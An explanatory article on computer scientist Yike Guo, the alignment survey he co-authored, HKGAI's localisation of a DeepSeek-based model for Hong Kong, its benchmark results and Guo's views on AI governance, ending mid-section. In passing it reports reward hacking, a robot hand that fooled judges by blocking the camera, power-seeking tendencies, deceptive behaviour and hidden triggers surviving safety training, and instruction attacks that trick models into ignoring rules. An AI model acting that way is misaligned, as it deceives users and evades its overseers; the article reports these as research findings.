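# Yike Guo on AI alignment research and AI governance in Hong Kong

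## Who is Yike Guo, and what does the alignment survey he co-authored say?

Yike Guo (郭毅可, born 1962) is a computer scientist from Shanghai who works on machine learning and data mining. He is provost, the senior academic officer, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). He also directs the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), which builds language models for the city with government funding. He and some two dozen others co-wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, a long review of research on making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It was first released in October 2023.

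Guo earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1985 and went to Imperial College London for what he expected to be a year of AI training. He stayed and finished a doctorate in computational logic in 1994. In 1998 he founded InforSense, an Imperial spin-out whose software processed large data sets for drug companies, and in 2002 he became a full professor. Biographies disagree about some of his later dates. HKUST's *Meet the Provost* lists him as founding director of Imperial's Data Science Institute from 2014, part-time dean of a computing school at Shanghai University from 2015 to 2020, and vice-president for research at Hong Kong Baptist University from 2020. He became HKUST's provost on 1 December 2022 and director of HKGAI in 2024.

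Some of his earlier collaborations drew press coverage in late 2023, after a Channel 4 documentary on Chinese influence in Britain. According to *Imperial prof developed military drone tech with China, documentary claims* (2023) in Felix, Imperial's student newspaper, Guo and co-authors from Shanghai University published eight papers between 2017 and 2020 on the combat, navigation and control of drone aircraft and drone boats. He also signed a deal for Jari, a Chinese research institute with close links to the military, to fund his institute. Guo replied that the papers were basic, open, peer-reviewed research and that the applications in them were illustrative. Imperial said that it ended the Jari agreement in 2021 after consulting the British government, that no research took place under it, and that it returned the money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Attempted Covert Military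 Drone Tie-Up With UK University*, emails obtained by the organisation UK-China Transparency show that Jari proposed military uses for the research in 2018, in a Mandarin message to another member of Imperial's staff. The papers are a more serious matter than the Jari deal, since one of them has "combat" in its title and the deal, by Imperial's account, produced no research.

### Language models and how people train them

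A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large amounts of existing text, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its predictions improve. The trained model can continue almost any passage, but it is not yet a dependable assistant, because the text it learned from contains plenty of both good and bad advice. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples they have chosen.

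The best-known method for the next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People mark the better of two answers to the same question. A second program, the reward model, then learns to score answers to match those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives about an 88% chance that a person prefers the first answer.

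Finally the language model trains against the reward model. For a question x and an answer y, it is pushed to maximise, on average,

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a model trained hard enough against it will find bad answers that score well.

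Comparisons also lose information. Guo and his co-authors repeat an example from earlier research in which option A always yields 1, while option B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. B is worth more on average, at 4, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so a system that learns from comparisons will favour A.

### The survey's definition of alignment

It is hard to tell how much of the survey is Guo's own work. Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu and Boyuan Chen of Peking University are listed first, while Guo is second from last, among the positions computer scientists usually keep for senior colleagues. The acknowledgments include no statement of who wrote which part. In July 2024 the three lead authors and Yaodong Yang, another co-author of the survey, published a Chinese-language account of the field under the same four aims, without Guo: Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques,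 and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*. HKUST also doesn't list alignment among his research interests. Based on this indirect evidence, the Peking University group most likely devised the scheme and Guo put his name to it, so the survey is poor evidence of his personal opinions. Its authors have revised the text since 2023, and it now discusses experiments from 2024.

They begin by acknowledging that alignment has no universally accepted definition. They define it, as above, as behaviour in line with human intentions and values. This definition needs clarifying, because an "intention" may be a literal instruction or the wish behind it, and the "human" may be one user or all of humanity.

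According to the survey, misalignment mostly begins when developers, who cannot write down what they want, train a system on a measurable proxy for it. One way this fails is reward hacking, where the score keeps rising but performance does not. Another is goal misgeneralization, where a system performs perfectly in training but has learned a different goal that fits the training data equally well. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the green grass under them, and fail when the cow is on a beach. A more troubling example in the survey is a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp a ball. It moved between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball, and the human judges approved. Doing what people want and getting their approval earn the same score during training, so which of the two a system has learned may become visible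 only later, in a situation where they require different actions.

The authors then break alignment into four aims, abbreviated as RICE. Robustness means that a system keeps working as intended in unfamiliar conditions and under deliberate attack. This applies to its objective as well as its skill, so a fluent chatbot is not robust if someone can use a cleverly worded prompt to get harmful instructions from it. Interpretability means that people can understand the system's internal reasoning, and that this reasoning is truthful and unconcealed. The authors want this because a dishonest system could pass any test that looks only at behaviour. Controllability means that people can direct, correct and switch off the system without resistance. Ethicality means that the system follows society's moral and social norms, for instance by not treating some groups worse than others.

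This definition is broad. A common rival standard requires only that a model be helpful, honest and harmless, and the survey presents RICE as an expansion of it, with robustness and controllability as the main additions. The survey calls the breadth "an explicit choice", on the grounds that alignment research is united by a common goal, while most fields are united by a common method. A narrow definition would therefore have left out research programmes whose members consider their work alignment. That is a fair reason for a survey, whose job is to map a field, but a definition that includes nearly everything desirable about an AI system gives little help in deciding which systems fall short.

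### One chatbot, once round the alignment cycle

The survey also contributes a scheme that divides alignment work into two halves. Forward alignment means training a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment means checking whether the system meets them, governing its use, and revising the requirements based on the findings. Each half has two parts, and its output is the input of the other half. For example, a pharmacy chain might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines.

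The company starts by turning the RICE aims into concrete, measurable requirements. The chatbot must never recommend more than the dose on the label. It must admit when it does not know, pass the customer to a pharmacist on request, and treat all customers alike.

The survey next covers learning from four forms of feedback: labels (the right answer to a given question), rewards (a score for one output), demonstrations (a record of an expert doing the task) and comparisons. The pharmacy uses demonstrations from its own staff and then RLHF. This may already cause trouble, since annotators without medical training tend to prefer confident answers, and the chatbot will learn to sound confident. This is a small example of scalable oversight, the problem of giving good feedback on work that the judges cannot properly assess. One remedy in the survey is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite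 sides in front of a less expert judge. The survey cites experiments in which debate helped weaker judges identify the correct answer.

So far the questions have all come from one pool. Learning under distribution shift deals with what happens when they change. Suppose that the training questions came from adults asking in tidy English about their own headaches. Real customers ask about toddlers, write in dialect, or pretend to be nurses in order to learn a lethal dose. One response is to add such cases to the training data, including hostile ones, which is adversarial training. Another is to change what training optimises. In a method called risk extrapolation, developers measure the error rᵢ separately for each group of questions and minimise

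r₁ + … + rₙ + α · Var(r₁, …, rₙ)

The variance term penalises a model that does very well on some groups and badly on others. This penalty is meant to outweigh what the model gains from a shortcut that works only for tidy English.

Assurance means gathering evidence that the training worked. The company runs standard safety tests, hires people to attack the chatbot (red teaming), and may use interpretability tools to look inside it. The testers might find that questions with poor spelling get less accurate answers. The survey reports research with a similar result, in which language models gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated.

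Testing cannot anticipate everything that happens in use, so the fourth part is governance, which means making and enforcing rules. The survey divides this work among governments, companies and third parties such as auditors and universities. In this example, a regulator might demand a risk assessment before launch, an outside auditor might check it, and the company would have to record complaints afterwards. The testers' finding and the complaints together lead to a new requirement of equal accuracy whatever the spelling, which begins the second round of training.

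The order of events in the story is simplified, since Guo and his co-authors insist that evaluation and governance run through the whole life of a system, including before training starts. They also intend the scheme to replace an older division between outer alignment (whether the objective that developers specify matches what they want) and inner alignment (whether the system's behaviour matches that objective). Critics had complained that people used those two terms in incompatible senses. The survey's first two parts correspond roughly to the old pair, and the third and fourth are additions. For a company like the pharmacy chain, this seems an improvement, since each part names a task that someone has to do on a particular day.

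### Catastrophic risks, and whose values count

"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" treats catastrophic risk from AI, up to human extinction, as a serious possibility. The central risk it describes is power-seeking. Money, access and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them whatever its goal. In support, the survey cites a mathematical proof that, under certain assumptions, the best strategies in a standard model of decision-making tend to gather power. It also cites tests in which language models often suggested power-seeking actions, and did so more after RLHF, and experiments published in 2024 showing that ordinary alignment training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour and hidden triggers from a model.

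None of this evidence settles the matter. The proof concerns ideal strategies, which trained systems may or may not approximate, and the tests record what models wrote when asked. The 2024 experiments are the most relevant to the survey's scheme because they show that forward alignment can appear to succeed and leave a false sense of safety. Guo and his co-authors admit that reliable tools for detecting such cases are still lacking. They also call parts of their worst scenarios speculative, but defend discussing them because waiting for certainty might mean waiting too long.

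Two further dangers don't fit neatly within the definition of alignment. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is aligned in the sense that it does what its user intends. A race between companies can also lead each of them to cut corners on safety, even if all would prefer to go slower. Guo and his co-authors place both dangers at the boundary of alignment and look to governance, including international agreements, to address them. They take no firm side on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. They report a prevailing view that releases so far pose no significant risk, but warn that this may not hold for more advanced systems.

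The example of the terrorist's chatbot also shows why "human values" cannot simply mean the user's values. Guo and his co-authors doubt that a complete set of universal values exists. They cite a questionnaire study across 20 countries by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which identified ten values that people recognise across cultures, but they caution that such findings may not apply to other times and places. They also criticise RLHF for usually treating its annotators as if they were one person. People disagree widely about contested questions, so choosing annotators implicitly means choosing which values the model is trained on.

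Their preferred remedy is democratic input, which means asking a large, representative sample of people and combining the answers by explicit rules. They acknowledge several difficulties. A third of the world's population has no internet access and would be missing from any online sample. In one experiment on AI-assisted consensus, people left out of a subgroup disagreed with statements it had agreed on. Values also change, so a system that permanently fixed today's values would fail in another way. For international projects, they say someone must first decide which civilisations to include and whether their values can be reconciled. They leave both questions open. HKGAI, which set out to fit a model to one city's laws and values, has a smaller version of the same problem.

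### Can four principles decide a case?

Even a society that agreed on its values would have to work out how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case. When principles conflict, or none is specific enough to settle the case, somebody has to use judgment. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, and on an empirical study by Buyl and colleagues of the preference data that developers use for alignment. In a large share of the cases they examined, the stated principles conflicted or gave no guidance, so annotators chose the label at their own discretion. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when the principles all supported the same choice. A company can therefore publish a list of principles, train on data that seems to follow it, and have a model whose real priorities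 came from unrecorded decisions by annotators.

RICE is open to this objection. If the pharmacy's managers told the chatbot to recommend the most expensive of several identical painkillers, controllability would favour obeying them and ethicality would favour telling the customer that the cheaper ones are identical. The survey presents its four aims "in no particular order", so RICE doesn't settle which should take priority.

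The survey partly answers this objection by describing the RICE aims as intermediate objectives in service of alignment. Developers are meant to turn them into concrete requirements for a given setting, then revise those requirements as problems appear. A rule that the chatbot must mention the cheapest equivalent product would settle the painkiller case, but someone has to write that rule, and the aims don't determine what it should be. The cycle establishes when and where that judgment is made, which has some value, but not who makes it. An annotator or the model will still have to settle the next unforeseen conflict.

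On assurance, Razeghi adds that many evaluations compare two ready-made answers to see which is better, whereas a model in use composes its own. A fixed set of answers doesn't capture the model's choices to ask a question back, refuse, or answer in part, or the effects of one reply on the rest of a conversation. A fixed test can be more misleading the further its answers are from those the model would actually produce. This counts against some of the data sets covered in the survey, and much less against red teaming and monitoring after launch, where testers see the model's own replies. Razeghi takes his remedy from the courts, where discretion is acceptable if the judge gives reasons that others can review. He would have developers log why one principle prevailed over another. In the pharmacy's case, the log would go to the people who rewrite the requirements, who would see how often the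 painkiller question had come up and who had been deciding it.

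## How did his centre align a language model with Hong Kong values, and did it work?

The Hong Kong government set up HKGAI in October 2023 under InnoHK, a programme that funds research centres. HKUST leads it, with other local universities as partners. 谢 (2026) gives the reasons for setting it up in *香港故事丨AI“香港仔”来了*, a feature for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Hong Kong depended on foreign commercial models, which came with service restrictions and data-security risks and did not suit the city's language or daily life. Guo told the agency that general-purpose models struggle with Hong Kong's mix of two written languages (Chinese and English) and three spoken ones (Cantonese, Mandarin and English).

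The centre began with little computing power or local text. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which prompted the team to build on DeepSeek's work, the South China Morning Post reported. 谢 said the adaptation took little more than a month. Guo, in China Daily, put development at about 18 months, presumably counting the earlier work. HKGAI-V1 came out in February 2025, and more than 70 government departments began trying it.

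HKChat, the chatbot for the public, followed in November 2025. It answers questions on topics such as bus arrivals, the weather and local laws. It had around 90,000 users within a week, according to The Star's *Hong Kong’s HKChat raises AI expectations as 90,000 users join app* (2025), and 500,000 registrations after 40 days, according to 谢. By June 2026 the centre counted nearly 750,000, according to its press release, which Finet reposted as *Agentic Hong Kong* (2026). That is about one account for every ten residents, though registrations don't show how many people still use the app.

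The June announcement also introduced HKGAI-V3. Shen reported in *Hong Kong launches DeepSeek-based AI model designed to run on domestic chips* that the centre built the model on DeepSeek V4 and that it can run on Chinese-made chips. Guo said at the launch that an agent using the model had worked for 28 hours without a break to produce a research report. More recently, HKChat gained a feature that turns a hummed tune or a photograph into a Cantonese pop song, according to Vin (2026) in *「港話通」推全新 AI 音樂功能 接駁自研 YuE2 大模型 憑相片哼唱即成原創廣東歌*.

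### From corrected answers to a trained model

*HKGAI-V1* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre aligned its first model. Guo is the corresponding author and one of only four authors, so the paper is much better evidence of his own approach than the alignment survey. However, its central technique comes from Aligner, a 2024 method by Jiaming Ji (the survey's first author) and others.

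The work starts with a set of questions about values, mathematics, coding and science. A model answers them, and local annotators correct the answers. For example, if the question were how much notice a landlord must give and the model answered according to mainland law, an annotator would rewrite the answer to fit Hong Kong law. Each item in the resulting data set contains the question x, the original answer yₒ and the corrected answer y_c.

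The team then trains a second model, HKValue-Aligner, to do the annotators' job. It reads a question and an original answer, and it learns to write the correction by minimising, on average,

−log μ(y_c | yₒ, x)

Here μ is the probability that HKValue-Aligner gives to the annotator's version. The loss is close to zero when μ is close to 1 and grows without limit as μ approaches 0.

Once trained, HKValue-Aligner can rewrite other answers without an annotator. The team combines each rewrite with the original answer to form a preference pair, treating the rewrite as the better answer. The team also produces preference pairs with a related method, learning from language feedback, in which a separate model critiques the language model's answers and the language model revises them.

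A reward model learns from the pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is equivalent to the σ(r₁ − r₂) of ordinary RLHF. If the two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The training loss for a pair is −log P for the answer marked as better. It is 0.31 in this example, and would be 1.31 if the reward model had scored them the wrong way round.

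Finally, RLHF trains HKGAI-V1 to earn high rewards, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. As a side effect, the penalty keeps HKGAI-V1 close to DeepSeek's model, which already had its own tendencies on political questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's training largely determined the model's "core capabilities and inherent biases".

In this part of the process, people judge values only at the first step, and the later steps copy and multiply their judgments. A bias shared by the annotators would therefore spread through the whole data set. Han and colleagues list the number of questions, the range of topics, and the annotators' consistency and demographic profile as crucial design issues for this step, and compare the task to designing a social science survey. But they give no figures for any of these issues. They also say that internal guidelines steered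 the alignment, but they do not print them.

The HKGAI-V1 paper concedes that its annotators may not represent the full range of opinion in the city. This is a serious concession because the survey Guo co-signed preferred to ask a large, representative sample. The paper mentions "public engagement" in passing but does not describe asking such a sample. The closest it comes to defining Hong Kong values is an evaluation criterion that refers to the city's mainstream social values, with law, fairness and diversity as examples. Few people in Hong Kong would object to that list, but it would not help an annotator with a question about the 2019 protests.

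### Local knowledge and law

The clearest improvement is in the model's knowledge. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HKMMLU, a test with 26,698 multiple-choice questions in 66 subjects. Many came from local school exams and quiz competitions, and 30.6% came from a Taiwanese test. HKGAI-V1 answered 81.4% correctly, compared with 76.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 70.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An unmodified DeepSeek model already had more than half of HKGAI-V1's lead over GPT-4o, and HKGAI's own work accounts for the remaining 4.8 points.

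Cao and colleagues had earlier reported a score of only 74.8% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's subject scores differ between the two papers while GPT-4o's are identical, so the centre may have retested a newer version of DeepSeek. HKGAI-V1 scores higher than DeepSeek-V3 whichever figure is used.

Han and colleagues' explanation for this lead is less convincing. They credit a pre-training corpus rich in Hong Kong material, but DeepSeek did the original pre-training, so the improvement over DeepSeek must come from the centre's later training. They say they did not fine-tune on the test data, but they report no check for overlap between the test and the local text they trained on. Exam questions circulate widely, so some of the 4.8 points may come from memorised answers.

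The local training did little harm to general ability. HKGAI-V1 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (90.44 against 90.80), and slightly higher on AGI-Eval, a test of reasoning (88.69 against 87.64).

HKGAI-V1 shows almost no improvement on SafeLawBench, which tests models on legal risks. The paper's results section gives it an average of 80.1% and calls this the highest of all the models. The table gives it 80.0%, below GPT-4o's 80.3%, and the closing discussion uses the table's figures. Category scores also differ, with critical personal safety at 82.4% in the text and 80.0% in the table. Most likely, some figures were left over from an earlier draft, but the mismatches are a reason to treat small differences elsewhere in the paper with caution.

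According to the table, HKGAI-V1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.3 points overall. It led on questions about fundamental rights, with 81.0% against GPT-4o's 79.3%, but trailed both other models by about three points on personal safety. These results do not show that the alignment training taught the model much about law.

NaVAB tests whether a model's answers match the values of different countries, using official statements and quotations from individuals. HKGAI-V1 scored above 0.92 in multiple choice for every country, including China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. These countries disagree on many issues, so the model was probably recognising each country's position rather than applying one of its own. When evaluators judged its free-form answers, it scored 0.514 for China and 0.509 for Britain. Razeghi described this weakness in tests built on ready-made answers. The paper also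 doesn't name Hong Kong among the countries, so NaVAB is weak evidence about Hong Kong values.

Guo co-authored HKMMLU, SafeLawBench and NaVAB, so overlapping groups of people decided what to teach the model and what to test it on. This isn't improper, since someone had to write a test about Hong Kong and his centre had the staff and the motive.

### What counts as a safe answer

Beaver-zh-hk has 2,508 samples covering 14 general risks and 15 specific to the region. HKGAI-V1 scored 88.95 for harmlessness, against 70.41 for DeepSeek-R1. The grader was GPT-4o, an odd choice for a project that exists because foreign models lack enough knowledge of Hong Kong, though clear written criteria could make up for some of the gaps.

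The model improved even more on Flames, from DeepSeek-R1's 30.12 to 68.06. Han and colleagues attribute this to their search tools and describe Flames as a test that needs up-to-date information. But they cite a 2023 paper on value alignment in Chinese as the source for Flames, so the value training may explain more of the gain than they suggest.

The test closest to the centre's purpose compared its model with ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It used 300 sensitive questions written by people, each with opposing "safe" and "unsafe" viewpoints. The questions fall into three groups: Hong Kong's sensitive topics, instruction attacks (prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules) and ordinary safety questions. Human evaluators sorted the models' answers.

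| Questions | Type of answer | HKGAI-V1 | Kimi | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong topics | Safe | 79% | 53% | 10.7% |
| | Standard refusal | 4% | 42% | 0.6% |
| | Unsafe | 17% | 5% | 88.7% |
| Instruction attacks | Safe | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| | Standard refusal | 15.5% | 29% | 29% |
| | Unsafe | 16.5% | 6% | 8% |
| Ordinary safety | Safe | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| | Standard refusal | 18% | 17% | 8% |
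| | Unsafe | 0% | 0% | 1% |

ChatGPT's score of 88.7% on Hong Kong topics reflects what the evaluators counted as unsafe as well as what the model wrote. They defined a safe answer as ethical, neutral and compliant with the laws of both mainland China and Hong Kong, and an unsafe one as controversial, risky or harmful. ChatGPT had the highest share of safe answers to ordinary safety questions, so it is not a generally unsafe model.

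According to Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), Hong Kong Free Press asked ChatGPT about the 2019 protests, and ChatGPT's answer concluded that the national security law had "significantly curtailed freedoms". DeepSeek's answer to the same question expressed faith in the "strong leadership of the central government". Under the benchmark's rules, an evaluator could easily mark ChatGPT's sentence as controversial, and so unsafe. DeepSeek's sentence is no less disputed in Hong Kong, but it carries no legal risk. Han and colleagues print none of the 300 questions, so readers can't check how the evaluators handled such cases.

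This standard can reasonably be defended for Hong Kong law, since a publicly funded chatbot has to obey the law where it operates and its developers need to know how often it might break it. The defence is weaker for mainland law, most of which does not apply in the city under "one country, two systems". The paper does not specify which mainland laws the evaluators had in mind. They may have meant the 2023 rules that, according to Euronews (2026), require AI companies to uphold "core socialist values". Hong Kong's people were never consulted, and it would be a stretch to call a model aligned with their values because it complied with those rules.

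Even by the centre's own definition of safety, it is unclear whether HKGAI-V1 is the safest of the three models. It gave unsafe answers to 17% of the questions on Hong Kong topics, compared with 5% for Kimi, partly because Kimi refused 42% of the time. Kimi therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid unlawful output, while HKGAI-V1 suits someone who wants an answer. Han and colleagues rank their model first because they count only the safe answers.

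HKGAI-V1 also gave more unsafe answers under instruction attacks than any other model tested. The HKGAI-V1 paper suggests that alignment may have created new weaknesses while adding regional safeguards. But the team did not run the attacks on the original DeepSeek model, so the weakness may have been there from the start. If the 300 questions divide evenly among the three groups, the difference from ChatGPT is only eight or nine answers, which could be chance.

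A separate test measured refusals on 100 questions about topics including historical events, social movements and freedom of expression. DeepSeek-V3 refused 56% of the questions and HKGAI-V1 refused 13%. HKGAI-V1 refused none when it used retrieval-augmented generation, which lets the model consult the centre's databases and search engines such as Google and Bing before it answers. The authors also classed 13% of the answers from HKGAI-V1 alone as "red-leaning" ideological templates, presumably the same 13 answers counted as refusals, and treated these as a fault to remove.

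This is the best evidence that the centre did more than relabel a mainland model as local. The researchers wanted a model that would discuss Hong Kong politics, and by their count they got one. They also rated all 100 of the retrieval system's answers as accurate, culturally sensitive and unbiased, which is harder to accept. People in Hong Kong disagree so deeply about some of these topics that a perfect score suggests the evaluators shared an outlook or applied a generous standard.

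### Tests from outside the centre

The government has offered assurances about safety, but little that an outsider could check. Two days after the February 2025 launch, the innovation minister, Sun Dong, said that a local company had just tested HKGAI-V1 and ranked it first in the world for safety. He was citing an undisclosed report, according to Yau's *Hong Kong’s DeepSeek-powered AI tool ranks first in world for safety*. He later told lawmakers that the centre would invite third-party experts to audit HKChat before its release, according to The Standard's *HK produced AI chatbot HKChat to be launched this year*. Those audits concerned cybersecurity and stability rather than how the chatbot answers political questions.

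Journalists have asked similar chatbots political questions, but there appears to be no published outside test of this kind for HKChat. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* reported that SenseChat, a Cantonese chatbot from the Chinese company SenseTime, could not answer when asked what the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown or the 2019 protests were about. The results for SenseChat and DeepSeek can't substitute for a test of HKChat, because HKGAI retrained its model partly to change how it handles such questions.

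An outside test of HKChat would have to do more than count refusals, because a chatbot can answer a question and still omit relevant facts. Euronews describes a study in which some Chinese chatbots answered a question about internet controls by saying that the authorities manage the internet "in accordance with the law," without mentioning the national firewall. A useful test would compare HKChat's answers with an agreed list of facts and use evaluators with different political views.

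Independent research on sovereign models in general gives some reason for doubt. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on questions about six countries. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and did not cover Hong Kong. GPT-4o scored 87.6% on the Korean questions, against 71.7% for HyperClovaX, a leading Korean model. GPT-4o also beat a Thai model on the Thai questions by almost 27 points, and a Nordic model did badly on questions about Norway. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was the exception, beating GPT-4o on the Chinese questions by 85.3% to 81.7%.

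HKGAI-V1 did better than most of these models, since it beat GPT-4o on local knowledge. Much of this is probably because HKGAI started with a stronger model. It adapted a 685-billion-weight DeepSeek model that was already ahead of GPT-4o on Hong Kong questions, while the developers of the Thai and Nordic models adapted versions of Llama 3 with about 8 billion weights. Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models they tested into breaking their rules, and concluded that developers of sovereign models often neglect basic safety while they concentrate on culture. HKGAI-V1's results under instruction attacks are consistent with that conclusion.

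All of the centre's scores on the Hong Kong tests are for HKGAI-V1, which is now two generations old. The centre's announcement of HKGAI-V3, reposted by Finet, gives numbers for efficiency and running time but no scores on those tests. Guo said at the launch that a model cannot understand boundaries and context until developers align it with local regulations and social values. He added that "technical benchmarks alone" are no longer enough to judge a model.

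## What does he say about how AI should be governed?

Guo has given his views on governance in interviews, speeches and press releases, though some are available only as a journalist's paraphrase. The most recent come from his speech at the HKGAI-V3 launch in June 2026, where he said that developers must align a model with local regulations and social values. The centre's press release, which Finet reposted, also quotes him comparing pre-training to raising a child and saying that "localization and security compliance" make the difference.

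Regulations and social values can conflict, and Guo does not rank them in the speech. It is also somewhat unclear whose values he means. He hoped V3 would become a "digital Hong Kong individual", meaning the model that best understands how the city's government and businesses think. A year earlier, in an interview for Lu's *Codebreakers of tomorrow* (2025) in China Daily, he said he wanted the model's opinions to reflect the common sense and values of the public. He proposed a local Turing test, which the model would pass if its answers were almost impossible to tell from those of Hong Kong residents. But residents disagree with their government and with one another on many issues, so a model could pass for one resident without representing the rest.

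### International rules and catastrophic risk

Guo has called for international regulation since at least December 2023. *AI works wonders in Hong Kong*, a feature from the city's trade promotion body, HKTDC, paraphrased him as wanting tight international rules because people can misuse AI, as they can any powerful tool. He said that accounting already has international regulations and that AI is "far more complex than accounting". Accounting is not an encouraging precedent, though, because its standards took decades to negotiate and American companies still use their own.

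On 4 July 2024, Guo spoke at a forum on governing frontier AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 史 (2024), in *双轮并行,“发展治理”成核心共识*, quoted him asking countries to share their experience of data security and align their laws. He counted about 33 countries and regions with AI-related laws. This must be a broad count, because according to a research note from Hong Kong's Legislative Council (2025), very few places apart from the European Union and mainland China had a dedicated law on AI risks as a whole. Guo also recommended protecting data with blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Blockchain can reveal whether data was tampered with after it was recorded, but not whether it was accurate or lawfully collected.

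Guo has said little on record about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The Standard's *Friday Beyond Spotlights Professor Guo Yike AI The Next Frontier*, a write-up of a television talk show from around early 2023, mentions public fears that AI was getting out of control and paraphrases him as calling AI definitely good and not evil. The HKTDC feature mentions films in which machines enslave humanity, but his reply there is about misuse. 史's article refers to "extreme risks" from AI, but the phrase is the reporter's, not Guo's. None of this shows that he dismisses the danger, since he put his name to a survey that treats human extinction as a serious possibility, and interviewers may not have asked him about such risks.

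Nate Sharadin, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong and a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, put catastrophic harm first in a July 2023 column for Hong Kong Free Press. His example was a language model that researchers had connected to chemistry tools so that it could plan the synthesis of compounds on its own. The researchers released the basic code to the public, and Sharadin pointed out that compounds include the nerve agents VX and sarin.

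Sharadin proposed that Hong Kong set up an office for AI similar to its Geotechnical Engineering Office, which the government created after landslides killed more than 150 people in June 1972. Hong Kong registers and inspects its slopes, and holds landowners and developers responsible for harm caused by negligence. The AI office would register models with certain capabilities, inspect them and enforce safety standards.

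A Hong Kong office would have trouble inspecting a model while a company trained it in California or Hangzhou, which is a good reason for the international rules Guo wants. But those rules could take many years. A local office could start with the models that people already use in the city, including HKGAI's.

### Data, and more than one route

Guo told Lu that there was "no easy shortcut" to good training data. He said that developers should consider whether their collection is legitimate and whether they have the owners' full permission. That is slightly weaker than a promise to get permission every time. His team's data sources include local news reports and social media. The team has data-sharing arrangements with some newsrooms, but it probably could not get permission from everyone who posts online.

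The team also generates synthetic data (artificial examples that don't come from real people) to avoid privacy problems. This may conflict with his aim of having data that captures what distinguishes Hong Kong people from other communities, because a program that generates synthetic data can only recombine what it has already learned about them. Any stereotypes in the program would end up in the new model.

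In August 2024 he gave an interview to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (杨, 张 and 张, 2024, *香港科技大学首席副校长郭毅可接受《环球时报》专访*). Asked about OpenAI's decision to block users in some countries, he replied that he had not paid it much attention and that restrictions might even free researchers to think for themselves. He said China did not need to measure its distance from the United States and should concentrate on solving problems that matter to people. He conceded that both Hong Kong and the mainland lagged behind Silicon Valley in their capacity to innovate, and thought this was a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power.

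He also questioned the idea that nobody else needed to build a general-purpose model once a few leading companies or government bodies had done so. In 2025 he told Lu that the idea of a single best route for AI was a fallacy. These remarks are mainly about research strategy, but they also matter for governance, because one team's errors and biases are less likely to reach everyone if several teams build different models. By the same reasoning, a government model should have competitors.

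### The case for government as first user

Guo made his fullest argument for government-led development in the same China Daily interview, which Lu partly quotes and partly paraphrases. He called this approach "the best, most cost-effective, most goal-oriented, and fastest" way for Hong Kong to achieve its technological ambitions. He meant more than funding, and said the "cleverest part" was that the government volunteered to be the first trial user.

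He gave three reasons. Government departments have many clearly defined tasks, in areas such as law, finance and environmental protection, so developers know what they are trying to improve. Research centres working alone might care more about academic achievement than about whether the product is pleasant to use. If large companies dominated development, commercial interests would distort the feedback.

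The first reason is the strongest. A civil servant who asks for a summary of a meeting can quickly tell whether the summary is good. According to Guo, the number of staff in the trial grew from about 1,000 in February 2025 to about 20,000 in early June, and the team released upgrades every month based on their comments. By these numbers the centre had plenty of testers, but they don't measure how much time the model saved the staff or how often it was wrong.

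The second reason draws too sharp a contrast between useful government projects and academics who write papers. The government-led centre has itself published nearly 700 papers since it was founded, according to its 2026 press release. Publishing them does no harm if the centre's products are also good.

The third reason leaves out the government's own interests. Civil servants will complain if the model drafts a bad letter, but they have less reason to complain if it describes a government policy too favourably, and some may prefer that. Companies may flatter customers to keep them, but they lose customers if their chatbots are evasive.

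In March 2025 the Ng Teng Fong Charitable Foundation and the property developer Sino Group also gave the project HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), mainly for the computing power and staff to build a public app. Guo welcomed private money as a way to open the model to the public sooner. Nothing suggests that the donors influenced the model's answers, but Guo wants it to give opinions on topics including housing, so it would be useful for someone outside the project to check.

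### Five kinds of sovereignty

The HKGAI-V1 paper of July 2025 makes government leadership part of a larger plan for sovereign AI, which Han and colleagues define as AI that a place governs and adapts to its own culture, ethics and law. They divide sovereign AI into five parts and set goals for each, to be reached with the next model, HKGAI-V2, or later.

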